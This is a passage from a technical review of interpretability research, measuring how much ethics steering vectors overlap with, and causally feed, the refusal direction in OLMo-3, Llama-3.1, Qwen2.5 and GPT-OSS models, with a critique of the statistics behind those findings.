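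Using more texts makes the measured cosine more precise but doesn't narrow the null distribution, which depends on the spread of the activations. At OLMo-3's decision token, a cosine has to exceed 0.46 (0.41 plus the margin of 0.05) to count as more than chance. Two directions with a cosine of 0.45, which share 20% of their squared length, could therefore fail the test however many texts the researcher used. Researchers who report a negative result should also give the smallest overlap that the test could have detected.

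The number of random directions also limits how small a p-value can be. With 100 directions, the minimum is 1/101. Luo and colleagues began with 100 for each of their three baselines, but correcting for three comparisons raised the minimum to 0.03, so no vector could have met their threshold of 0.01. They needed at least 299 per baseline and used 320. They also ran their whole procedure on a vector that makes a model continue English text in French, to confirm that a vector with an obvious effect could pass.

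### What to report

A report of the overlap between an ethics vector and the refusal direction should state:

- the signed cosine, and any projection fraction along with the number of dimensions in the subspace, both raw and standardized
- the layer, the token position of each direction, and the number of texts on each side of each contrast
- the participation ratio at that position, the number of texts behind it, and the largest share of variance in any one dimension
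- the null's median and 95th percentile, how the researcher generated the random directions, and how many there were
- the scores of held-out moral directions at the same position, and of at least one direction with no moral content
- the split-half reliability of both directions, and a confidence interval for the overlap
- the smallest overlap that would have counted as more than chance

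## What has been measured across model families, layers and training stages

Most measurements show little overlap between refusal and moral content. In the instruction-tuned OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that no vector in his moral subspace shares more than about 2% of its squared length with the refusal direction. But the overlap is larger in some other models and at other token positions. Parts of the method would also tend to give a low score even if refusal depended heavily on moral content.

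### Refusal and the moral subspace

Reblitz-Richardson projected the refusal direction onto his three-dimensional moral subspace in four models, at a layer halfway through each. Three are versions of OLMo-3-7B: the base model, Instruct, and Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, also reasons first. In the two reasoning models, he also read refusal at positions other than the decision token.

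| Model | Decision token | End of the request | Within the reasoning | After the answer | Null, 95th percentile | Moral-family band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 base | 0.33 (11%) | | | | 0.29 | 0.54–0.66 (29–44%) |
| OLMo-3 Instruct | 0.14 (2%) | | | | 0.26 | 0.52–0.64 (27–41%) |
| OLMo-3 Think | 0.10 (1%) | 0.29 (8%) | 0.35 (12%) | | just over 0.30 | 0.54–0.67 (29–44%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.19 (4%) | 0.47 (22%) | 0.52 (27%) | 0.25 (6%) | 0.32–0.34 | 0.65–0.76 (42–58%) |

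The percentages are squared projection fractions, meaning the fraction of a direction's squared length that lies in a given subspace. For refusal, the subspace is the moral subspace, and the percentage is the highest squared cosine similarity that any vector in it could have with the refusal direction. For the moral-family band, the direction is a held-out moral direction, and the subspace is the span of the other two.

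Every refusal score is below the band for its model, so refusal is less like the moral directions than they are like one another. The score for OLMo-3 Instruct is also well below the chance null, but the base model's 0.33 is above the null's 95th percentile. That is still short of the 0.34 that his margin of 0.05 requires, so he doesn't count it as an overlap, though he would have with a margin of 0.03. The Instruct result depends less on such choices. Refusal still scored below the null, 0.155 against 0.252, when he replaced his subspace with one spanned by directions for the six moral foundations.

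The largest overlap is in GPT-OSS's written reasoning, where refusal scores 0.52, clearly above the null of 0.32 to 0.34. But that null may be too low. When the moral directions were rebuilt inside the reasoning, the null was 0.64 in GPT-OSS and 0.40 in OLMo-3 Think, both above the refusal scores there. Reblitz-Richardson maintains that the original comparison still stands. The two tests use different versions of the moral subspace, so the 0.64 isn't an exact replacement for the original null. Still, it is hard to call 0.52 unusual when random directions can score higher at the same position.

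Much of that overlap also seems to come from harm. Within the reasoning, the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.57 with the harm direction, but only 0.22 with the part of the moral subspace perpendicular to harm. A moral vector with no harm component could therefore share at most about 5% of its squared length with refusal there, compared with 27% for moral vectors in general. After standardizing, the two cosines are 0.49 and 0.13. At the end of the request, refusal and harm have a cosine of 0.977, but he built the two directions from overlapping contrasts at that token and calls the result close to tautological.

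Harm may overlap with moral content more than refusal does in OLMo-3 as well. Reblitz-Richardson reports 0.46 for the harm direction and the moral subspace. If this is a projection fraction like the others, the harm direction can account for at most 21% of the squared length of a vector in that subspace, about ten times the limit for refusal. An ethics vector could then contain very little of the refusal direction and a fair amount of the harm direction. Zhao and colleagues made Llama 3 refuse nearly all harmless requests by steering along its harm direction, so an ethics vector could still cause refusals even if it overlaps little with the refusal direction.

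### How many families the projections cover

The paper states that refusal falls below the moral-family band on every model tested. However, the table covers only two model families, with rows for GPT-OSS and three versions of OLMo-3. The study has no such comparison for Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, which are also in its panel.

For Qwen and Llama there are only uncalibrated projections. Reblitz-Richardson projects refusal onto a subspace of moral-foundation directions and reports fractions of 0.127 in Qwen, 0.071 in Llama and 0.104 in OLMo-3, or 1.6%, 0.5% and 1.1% when squared. All three fractions are about two to three times what arbitrary directions would give, but there is no usable covariance-matched null for Qwen and Llama, where a few dimensions dominate the variance. He argues that these dimensions don't distort the raw projections, but his argument rests on an audit he hasn't released.

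The raw numbers suggest that the overlap is small in all three families. In OLMo-3, the average absolute cosine between refusal and the individual foundation directions is 0.06. By comparison, the foundation directions that Reblitz-Richardson built in the smaller OLMo-2 1B have an average cosine of about 0.25 with one another. The raw numbers aren't enough to rank the families, because a difference between 0.127 and 0.071 could come from the outlier dimensions alone.

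Even the calibrated scores are hard to compare between models. The texts behind the moral-family bands differ somewhat between models, and Reblitz-Richardson treats only comparisons within a model as findings. GPT-OSS also has its own outlier dimension, which holds about 70% of the variance in activations on the moral and neutral texts. GPT-OSS's scores are all higher than the corresponding ones for OLMo-3 Think, but this doesn't establish that the refusal direction overlaps more with moral directions in GPT-OSS than in OLMo-3.

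### Refusal and moral judgment

Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal and judgment directions across more model families, reading both at the decision token in OLMo-3 Instruct, Qwen and Llama. The paper compares the cosine between the two directions with the cosines of random pairs drawn to match the activations at that token. The last column below is an estimate that assumes the random cosines are normally distributed around zero.

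| Model | Cosine, ignoring sign | Random pairs, 95th percentile | Squared share | Random pairs closer to perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 Instruct | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1% | about 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 10% | about 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.6% | about 24% |

None of the cosines is high enough to count as an overlap. In OLMo-3 and Llama, a vector built from approving and disapproving verdicts would contain almost none of the refusal direction.

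Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low cosines in these two models as "active separation", meaning that the model keeps the two decisions apart. The data are consistent with this, but also with refusal and judgment being unrelated. About a third of random pairs in OLMo-3, and about a quarter in Llama, are at least as close to perpendicular, so two unrelated directions could easily have produced these cosines.

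Qwen's result is the weakest of the three. Its cosine of 0.32 is 0.15 below the 0.47 needed to count as an overlap (the 95th percentile plus the margin), whereas OLMo-3 falls short by about 0.35 and Llama by 0.48. Qwen's shortfall also depends on standardizing the activations, which changes both the cosine and the null, and he says the result meets his criterion only after that correction. This matters because his two corrections for outliers gave conflicting answers on Qwen's refusal projection. The cosine of 0.32 could still be a real relationship that the test is too weak to detect. If so, a Qwen judgment vector would share 10% of its squared length with refusal, enough to have a noticeable effect at a high steering strength.

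### From base model to chat model

Reblitz-Richardson tracked the moral subspace across 25 published checkpoints from OLMo-3's training. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the subspace already had a cosine of 0.869 with its version at the end of pretraining, and this rose to 0.999 as pretraining continued. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example replies, then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757 with the base model's. The later stages, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, left that cosine between 0.757 and 0.759.

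The refusal direction changed much more. Since a base model hasn't learned to refuse, Reblitz-Richardson built a precursor from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Its cosine with the Instruct model's refusal direction was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. That is roughly twice the null's 95th percentile of 0.070, so the base model contains a weak trace of the later direction. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints from late pretraining, while the precursor settled into its final form.

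He compares the 0.155 with the 0.999 for moral content and concludes that refusal is largely a product of post-training, while the moral subspace is inherited from pretraining. That may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the 0.999 measures stability within pretraining, where the refusal precursor was also stable (its cosine rose from 0.93 to 1.0). Between the base model and the chat model, the similarity is 0.757 for moral content and 0.155 for refusal, so moral content also changed, but much less.

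Token position could account for part of the remaining gap. Reblitz-Richardson measured the moral direction on ordinary text, which a base model handles well, but measured the refusal direction at a template token whose role the model learns mostly in fine-tuning. Almost any direction measured at that token might change a lot between the two models. A useful control would be to measure a direction unrelated to refusal, such as one for the language of the request, at the same token before and after fine-tuning. If that direction also turned by 80 degrees, the low cosine would be weak evidence of a change specific to refusal.

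The same problem affects the drop in overlap from 0.33 in the base model to 0.14 in the Instruct model, because the two scores may measure different things. The base model doesn't yet refuse, so the direction derived from harmful and harmless requests is closer to a harm direction, and harm appears to overlap with the moral subspace more than refusal does. The drop therefore may not mean that post-training moved refusal away from moral content.

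An independent study supports the claim that post-training reshapes refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three kinds of data: example replies, example replies that include reasoning about safety, and pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They built a direction from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, every training method moved the direction away from the base model's. They show the cosines with the base model's direction only as curves, so the paper gives no exact figure to compare with 0.155.

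The refusal direction also depended on the training method. Training on example replies and training on preferences gave directions that were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. The data can't explain this, because example training used the same prompts with and without reasoning, while preference training used a different set. One possible explanation is that a model trained to reason first has less need to settle on a refusal before it begins to write. That would fit the results for OLMo-3 Think and GPT-OSS, where the refusal direction overlaps with moral content more within the reasoning than at the decision token.

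Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences either. When Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the directions from resampled prompts, the cosines with the originals stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. How much of an ethics vector is refusal could therefore differ between two chat models with the same base, although none of these measurements involved a moral direction.

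In an exploratory LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace built directions for seven kinds of harm at layer 15 of OLMo-3-7B, across 39 checkpoints. The directions from the post-training checkpoints were similar to one another and clearly different from those in pretraining, with a marked shift at supervised fine-tuning. All seven moved in much the same way, and so did the average for harmless prompts. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning reorganizes the whole space, in which case the 40-degree turn of the moral subspace may have little to do with morality.

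Their results are also a reason for caution when judging how early a model has learned something. Their directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly near the start of training, when the model had learned next to nothing. Rewording the test prompts lowered the score at early checkpoints from above 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 (0.5 is chance). Reblitz-Richardson reports that a probe for moral content was 100% accurate at all 25 of his checkpoints, but moral vocabulary could have produced some of that early accuracy too.

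### Overlap by layer

Each row of the projection table comes from a single layer, so the table can't show whether the overlap is larger at other layers. The best layer-by-layer measurements are for the harm and refusal directions. *HARC*, a July 2026 paper on training models to refuse more robustly, measured the cosine between the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

In Llama, the cosine peaks around layer 12 of 32 and then falls through layers 20 to 28. By layer 27, the two directions are nearly perpendicular. An ethics vector that consisted mostly of the harm direction would therefore contain much more refusal at layer 12 than at layer 27, even if it were built from the same texts. Reblitz-Richardson took his Llama readings at layer 16, after the peak but before the directions separate.

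*HARC* reports a different profile for Qwen. The cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with only a modest rise in layers 13 to 19 and a sharper one at layer 28, the last. The layer that best separates harm from refusal in one family may therefore be a poor choice in another, even at the same relative depth.

The researchers extended the comparison to Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B, with one selected layer per model. Harm and refusal were most clearly separate in Llama and Gemma and most entangled in Mistral and Qwen. Qwen counts as entangled only by comparison, given how low its cosine is in most layers. The selection also favors separation, because the formula for choosing a layer multiplies four quantities and one of them is

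$$1 - |\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{refusal}})|$$

A layer where the two directions nearly coincide would score close to zero, below almost any other layer. The comparison can therefore show only that each family has a layer where harm and refusal are fairly distinct, not that they are distinct in general.

The harm and refusal directions come from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The researchers read harm at the last token of the instruction and refusal at a template token after it, so the depth profile partly measures how much the model's activations change between those two tokens. In Llama, the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts looks similar at both tokens at layer 12, but not in later layers. This may well be because refusal has formed by then, but these prompts alone aren't enough to show that, because the model also tends to refuse the harmful ones.

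*HARC* avoids this problem with a second pair of directions, built from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. The refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers to the same requests, and the harm direction is the average for harmful answers minus the average for benign ones. The cosine between them fell from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27 in Llama, but rose from 0.42 to 0.69 in Qwen. Three unrelated averages with equal spread would give a cosine of about -0.5, not 0, because the average for harmful answers enters the two directions with opposite signs. A positive cosine means that refusals differ from benign answers in some of the same ways as harmful answers do, but to a greater degree. Refusals might, for instance, contain more words about danger and the law. An ethics vector built from the text of replies could pick up the same vocabulary.

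The length of the refusal vector also varies with depth. Nguyen and colleagues divided it by the typical size of the activations at each layer. In Llama and Qwen, this relative length peaked between layers 22 and 30 and then declined after training on example replies or preferences. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network with no sharp peak. The vector's length is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, so a steering push that covers half of that distance at one layer might cover much more or less of it at another. Even if an ethics vector had the same cosine with refusal at every layer, its effect on refusals could differ between layers.

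### What could make the overlap look small

The low scores are consistent with refusal having little to do with moral content, but they may also partly reflect where Reblitz-Richardson took his measurements. He read moral content from the text and refusal from the decision token, and he acknowledges that this difference in position favors a low score. His two reasoning models give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Refusal scored lowest at the decision token in both models, with 0.10 there and 0.29 at the end of the request in Think, and 0.19 and 0.47 in GPT-OSS.

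Reading refusal at a different token also changes what the direction represents, since "refusal" at the end of the request is almost the same as harm. A cleaner test would measure moral content and refusal at the same token. That wouldn't work at OLMo-3's decision token, where even known moral directions score below the null. GPT-OSS's decision token is just as narrow, but moral directions built there still score slightly above the null (0.53 against 0.48). A low refusal score on those directions would be better evidence of separation than the current 0.19, though the small gap above the null leaves little room for error.

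The choice of null also affects the result. In OLMo-3 Instruct, activations vary less along the refusal direction than along nearly all the random directions in the covariance-matched null, while the moral directions are closer to the middle of the range. Random directions with as little variance as refusal would probably score below 0.26 on the moral subspace, so refusal's score of 0.14 might be above a fairer baseline. That score is already about five times that of an arbitrary direction. A fairer null could therefore reveal a small overlap where this one detects none, but the overlap would still be capped at 2%.

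It is also somewhat unclear which refusal direction Reblitz-Richardson measured. He describes it in one place as the difference between requests the model refuses and requests it answers, and in another as the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The distinction matters because OLMo-3 Instruct refused only 62% of a held-out set of harmful requests in one test, and about 17% of the most serious requests in a set that varied the user's intent while keeping the wording similar. A harmful-minus-harmless direction for this model would therefore average in many harmful requests that it was about to answer.

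Joad and colleagues tested how much a refusal direction depends on the contrast used to build it. They compared several directions with a reference built from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. New directions built from the same contrast had an average cosine of 0.70 with the reference. The cosine was 0.68 for directions that separated refused from answered harmful requests, and 0.39 for those that separated refused from answered harmless requests. They conclude that the usual refusal direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign requests and isn't a general axis of refusal.

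For OLMo-3, this ambiguity probably doesn't threaten the finding of low overlap. If the direction partly represents harm, and harm overlaps with the moral subspace more than refusal does, a purer refusal direction should score even lower than 0.14. The ambiguity matters more for the finding's scope, because a low score for refusals of harmful requests is weak evidence about refusals of harmless ones, the failure that a user of an ethics vector would most want to avoid.

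Nearly all of the calibrated figures come from one author, who used one set of methods and four main models. He registered his decision rules before computing the main results, and he has published his code and most of the underlying data, so other researchers can check the calculations. Checking them wouldn't show whether other moral texts, or another way of building the subspace, would change the results.

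Several independent groups have found, as *HARC* does, that harm and refusal are separate at some layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports cosines between refusal and a persona vector of -0.18 in Llama and -0.28 in Qwen at layer 20, compared with less than 0.05 for random vectors. The squared cosines are 3% and 8%, so a vector with no explicit moral contrast can overlap with refusal more than any vector in OLMo-3's moral subspace can. None of this independent work repeats the central measurement, the projection of refusal onto a moral subspace with a matched null and known moral directions for comparison.

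The more serious gap is that the measurements don't cover vectors that contrast good conduct with bad, the kind that people usually build to make a model behave better. The 2% cap needn't hold for these. The closest independent results come from two older studies of Llama 2, in which a vector for a selfish user had a cosine of 0.88 with refusal and vectors for biased answers had negative cosines. The answer format inflated the 0.88 figure, and neither study used a covariance-matched null. Still, the results suggest that a contrast between good and bad could overlap with refusal far more than a contrast between moral and neutral, so a calibrated measurement would be most useful for good-versus-bad vectors.

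## Testing whether refusal uses the moral content

Two directions can be perpendicular at every layer and still have a causal link, because a later layer can read one and write to the other. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per token, with moral content along m = (0, 1) and refusal along r = (1, 0), and a later layer adds half of whatever it finds along m to r:

$$h' = h + 0.5\,(m \cdot h)\,r$$

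Adding 4m just before this layer doesn't move the activation toward refusal at that point, but after the layer the activation has moved 2 units toward refusal. If the 0.5 were 0, the angle between m and r would be the same, but adding 4m would cause no movement toward refusal. The low overlap in OLMo-3 is therefore compatible with refusal depending heavily on moral content or not at all.

Real models contain links of this kind. The harm direction that Zhao and colleagues found is nearly perpendicular to refusal, yet it can cause refusals. In Llama 3, steering worked best at layer 9 for harm and at layer 11 for refusal, as one would expect if harm feeds into refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested that link more directly in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few recurring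 features. Changing the features for specific kinds of harm lowered the activity of the refusal features at the end of the prompt by 48% in Gemma-2-2B and 51% in Llama-3.1-8B. Changing a random set of features a hundred times as large lowered it by only 5% and 19%.

Researchers can also work backward from refusal. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) calculated which small changes at layer 5 would most alter a model's position along the refusal direction at layer 15. Perpendicular directions sometimes interact, but *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* also reports some that barely affect each other.

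All of this work concerns what reaches refusal in general, or harm in particular. Reblitz-Richardson tested moral content more broadly.

### Interchange patching

His method, interchange patching, replaces part of the activations on one input with those from a matched input. In his illustrative pair, one user wants help embezzling an employer's funds and the other wants help handling them honestly. The basic test has three steps:

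1. Run the model on the embezzlement request and record its position along the refusal direction at the decision token.
2. Run it on the honest request and save the activations.
3. Run the embezzlement request again, swap in the saved activations at a chosen layer, let the remaining computation run, and read the refusal position again.

If the position falls, something that differs between the two requests at that layer affects refusal. To find out what, the researcher swaps only part of the activation. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general definition, which fixes a chosen subspace to the value it takes on the other input and leaves everything else alone. If the columns of U are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched activation is

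$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + U U^{\top} (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here the base is the embezzlement request and the source is the honest one. Suppose each token's activation has three numbers, the base activation is (4, 1, 2), the source activation is (1, 1, 5), and the only moral direction is (0, 0, 1). The patched activation is then (4, 1, 5), which takes its moral part from the honest request and the rest from the embezzlement request.

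The transfer coefficient compares the partial swap with the full one:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change in the readout when only } k \text{ moral dimensions are swapped}}{\text{change in the readout when everything is swapped}}$$

A coefficient of 1 means the k dimensions reproduce the whole effect, and 0 means they reproduce none of it. In Reblitz-Richardson's first 23 pairs, the full swap changed the refusal readout in OLMo-3 by -0.083, and swapping only his three-dimensional moral subspace changed it by -0.028, a coefficient of 0.34. Swapping three random dimensions changed it by only -0.0005, so the effect depends on which dimensions are swapped.

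A low coefficient could mean either that later layers don't use the swapped dimensions or that the two requests hardly differ in them. To distinguish these cases, Reblitz-Richardson also measures the swap's effect on moral judgment. If a swap moves the model's position along the judgment direction but not along the refusal direction, the swapped dimensions did contain a moral difference, but it had little effect on refusal.

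However, matching pairs this closely limits what patching can detect. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way. The embezzlement pair differs mostly in harm, so patching can't show whether refusal depends on moral content that both requests share. A pair of harmless requests, one loyal and one disloyal, would test whether refusal depends on loyalty, which may hardly differ within the existing pairs.

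### Widening the patch in OLMo-3

In his main experiment, Reblitz-Richardson swapped 1, 3, 8 and then 16 moral dimensions, starting with those along which his moral and neutral texts differed most. The 42 pairs of requests are the original 23 plus 19 of the 48 he wrote for the replication, which passed the same screening as the originals.

| Moral dimensions swapped | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal, all 42 pairs | 95% interval for refusal | Original 23 pairs | New 19 pairs |
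|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | -0.01 to 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The effect on judgment keeps growing as the patch covers more dimensions, whereas the effect on refusal stops growing after three. Swapping all 16 dimensions still leaves out about 76% of the effect on refusal, so most of what refusal responds to lies outside the moral basis. Similarly, swapping everything except the three-dimensional moral subspace reproduced 76% of the full effect on refusal in the original pairs.

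Swapping a single harm direction transferred 0.33 to refusal, at least as much as all 16 moral dimensions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 reads harm, while judgment reads moral content more broadly. He summarizes the table in a formula with one adjustable number, a ceiling of 0.25:

$$R_{\text{refusal}}(k) \approx \min(0.25,\; R_{\text{judgment}}(k))$$

The formula fits with a typical error of 0.023, but this is a weak test because three of the four refusal figures are nearly equal, and any constant close to them would also fit.

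The conclusion also applies more to the moral part of the effect than to refusal as a whole. Harm transferred 0.33, which leaves two-thirds of the effect unexplained. Even if the harm direction and the 16 moral dimensions contributed entirely separately, they would add up to only 0.57. The remainder may include wording differences between the paired requests and harm that one direction can't capture, since Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction varies by topic.

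Tracing which parts of the model produce refusal didn't identify the remainder either. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head in OLMo-3 contributes to the refusal direction at the decision token. The top head accounts for 11.7% of the total he attributes to heads, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. None of the top ten draws mainly on moral content or mainly on harm.

The single dimension in the first row of the table captures 97% of the average difference between the moral and neutral texts, so an ethics vector computed as the difference in means between those texts would point in almost the same direction. Yet swapping that dimension changed neither refusal nor judgment much, so the direction that best separates moral from neutral text is evidently not the one that matters most for either decision. The dimension is still somewhat related to harm, with a cosine of 0.35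 with the harm direction. Steering along it could also still have an effect, because steering can move an activation much further in that direction than two matched requests differ.

### Taking harm out of the patch

The similar effects of the harm patch and the moral patch don't prove that they work through the same content. The harm direction lies partly outside the moral subspace, so each patch might move refusal for its own reasons. To check, Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the three-dimensional moral subspace and swapped what was left, using the original 23 pairs:

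| What he swapped | Change in refusal |
|---|---|
| Everything | -0.0833 |
| The moral subspace | -0.0282 |
| The harm direction alone | -0.0261 |
| The moral subspace without harm | -0.0133 |
| Three random dimensions | -0.0005 |

About half of the moral subspace's effect on refusal remained after harm was removed. If the subspace affected refusal only through harm, the effect should have dropped close to zero. This fits poorly with his statement that almost all of the subspace's specific effect is harm, although he acknowledges a small remainder.

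The size of that remainder is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from -0.023 to -0.005, which excludes zero and suggests a real effect. But the estimate is smaller in magnitude than the minimum detectable effect of 0.0238, the smallest true effect the experiment could be expected to detect reliably. When an experiment does detect a smaller effect, it tends to overestimate it, because the estimates that happen to come out large are the ones that can be distinguished from noise.

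The limit of 0.0238 may be too strict for this patch, since Reblitz-Richardson applies the same limit to every patch and this one seems to have been less noisy than most. By the usual convention, the limit for an interval this narrow would be about 0.013, almost exactly the size of the estimate. With either limit, the result is too close to the limit to establish that refusal in OLMo-3 uses moral content other than harm, but it is also not evidence that refusal doesn't use such content.

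### How firm the OLMo-3 result is

The contrast between refusal and judgment is the central finding, but its statistical support is mixed. For the three-dimensional moral subspace, transfer to judgment exceeds transfer to refusal by 0.21 in the 42 pairs, with a 95% interval of -0.07 to 0.39. The interval includes zero, so the two transfers could be equal. Reblitz-Richardson had calculated beforehand that 42 pairs would be too few and that about 140 would be enough. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of pairs, so 140 pairs should cut the width from 0.46 to about 0.25. If the difference stayed at 0.21, the interval would then exclude zero.

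He bases his argument on the shape of the curves instead. With 16 dimensions, the interval for refusal ends at 0.41, well below the 0.66 for judgment, and the same is true with 8 dimensions. This is reasonable evidence of a gap, but it ignores the uncertainty in the judgment figures. Every run uses the same group of pairs to measure judgment, so the replication repeated only the refusal curve. The 19 new pairs were also indeterminate on their own, although the gap had the same sign.

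Reblitz-Richardson's conclusions have changed as he has collected more data. In his methods note, he says he first concluded from 11 pairs that refusal uses features outside the moral subspace. He had compared two patches by checking which exceeded its detection limit, but a difference on that test can reflect statistical power rather than a difference in kind. With 23 pairs and a comparison of ratios, he concluded only that the moral subspace transfers less than the full patch. He made the claim about harm when he used the wider patches. He published each revision along with his advance plans, so readers can see which conclusions came after the data.

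Reblitz-Richardson's measure, the model's position along the refusal direction, is also limited because it can change without changing the reply. This matters for OLMo-3, which seldom refused even the most serious requests in his graded series.

### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The same test gave a very different result in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgment | Harm direction alone |
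|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, moral dimensions reproduced most of the effect on refusal, about the same share as for judgment. The harm direction alone reproduced noticeably less. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusal uses broad moral content. If so, an ethics vector could make Llama refuse more often even if it had no refusal or harm component, because later layers would turn its moral content into refusal. The researcher could not detect this from either cosine. In the landlord's letter example, the model could in fact be refusing because of the tenant's interests.

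Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the moral dimensions merely represent harm. He weighted each dimension by how much it contributed to refusal and found that the harm direction covers only 3.6% of the result. He then used requests of graded seriousness to build four harm dimensions, which covered 21%. Four dimensions built from positive and negative sentiment covered 24%, so harm accounts for no more of the moral content behind Llama's refusals than sentiment does. Some of this "moral" content may be emotional tone, but neither harm nor sentiment accounts for most of it.

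The Llama figures can't be separate contributions, since 0.85 and 0.59 add up to more than 1. The moral and harm patches may carry some of the same information, or either may be enough on its own to trigger the response. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which tests ways of detecting misleading patches, cites earlier work showing that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

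It also warns that a patch could inflate a high score like Llama's by working through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose the two requests differ along direction a, which later layers ignore, and are identical along direction b, which later layers use. If a researcher swaps the direction halfway between a and b, the difference along a produces a change along b too. Refusal then changes, although neither direction normally carries the difference between the requests to refusal. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. The near-zero results for random directions in OLMo-3 rule out a crude version of the problem in that model, but not one specific to the chosen dimensions.

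For Qwen2.5-7B, Reblitz-Richardson had only 19 usable pairs. The transfer to refusal was 0.54 (interval 0.42 to 0.69). The whole interval is above the 0.38 for harm alone, so Qwen's refusal seems to use more than the single harm direction. But transfer to judgment was only 0.12 higher than transfer to refusal (interval -0.04 to 0.25), so he couldn't tell whether refusal uses as much moral content as judgment does, and the result is indeterminate by his own rules.

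He has no patching result for GPT-OSS-20B. No single direction he tried controlled refusal there, so patching a few dimensions might not change refusal, whatever they contained. The only evidence is that, within the model's written reasoning, the refusal direction is closer to harm (cosine 0.49) than to the rest of the moral subspace (0.13). That resembles his account of OLMo-3, but patching was meant to go beyond this kind of geometric evidence.

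### Why the layer changes the verdict

Reblitz-Richardson first tested Llama at layer 16, as he had with OLMo-3. Swapping the content raised refusal in some pairs and lowered it in others, with a median change of +0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The same swap shifted judgment consistently, so the patch was working.

The choice of requests was part of the problem. Llama refused the harmful ones 83 to 100% of the time, so its position along the refusal direction had little room to change. When the full swap has almost no effect, calculating the transfer coefficient means dividing by a number close to zero. The interval for one comparison of coefficients ran from -2.3 to 4.9, and Reblitz-Richardson calculated that no feasible number of extra pairs would narrow it enough to be useful.

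He then wrote 36 pairs around the level of seriousness where Llama refuses about half the time. At layer 16, adding harmful content raised the refusal readout by 0.142, but removing it changed the readout by only -0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing harmful content did have a consistent effect at earlier layers:

| Layer where he removed the harmful content | Change in Llama's refusal readout |
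|---|---|
| 8 | -0.12 |
| 12 | -0.11 |
| 14 | -0.20 |
| 16 | -0.014 |

His explanation is that Llama's refusal has already formed by layer 16. A patch there would change the content after the model has used it, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that refusal doesn't depend on the content. In OLMo-3, removing harmful content at layer 16 still lowered refusal. But adding harmful content at that layer still raised Llama's refusal, which his explanation doesn't fully account for. It may be more accurate to say that Llama's refusal is hard to undo by layer 16.

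An independent experiment confirms that the choice of layer matters. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) swapped the component that distinguishes harmful from benign requests at four layers in each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In both models, the effect on refusal was large at one middle layer and much smaller at the others where the replies were still usable, including the layers where harmful and benign requests were easiest to tell apart. A researcher who chooses the layer where a direction best separates the texts may therefore test the wrong layer.

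Reblitz-Richardson chose layer 12 for the comparison because it comes before refusal has formed in Llama, and he tested OLMo-3 there too. He acknowledges that any layer from 8 to 14 would have met this requirement. *HARC* found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama are closest around layer 12, so the 0.59 for harm alone might be lower at another layer.

The change of layer also weakens the conclusion about OLMo-3. Judgment exceeds refusal by 0.42 at layer 16 but by only 0.10 at layer 12. The layer-12 difference is smaller than the 0.12 he calls unresolved in Qwen, yet he describes OLMo-3's refusal as reading harm there. Llama and OLMo-3 differ by more, with transfer to refusal of 0.85 in Llama and 0.43 in OLMo-3 at the same layer. This gap is the best evidence that refusal uses more moral content in some models than in others, though he gives no interval for either figure.

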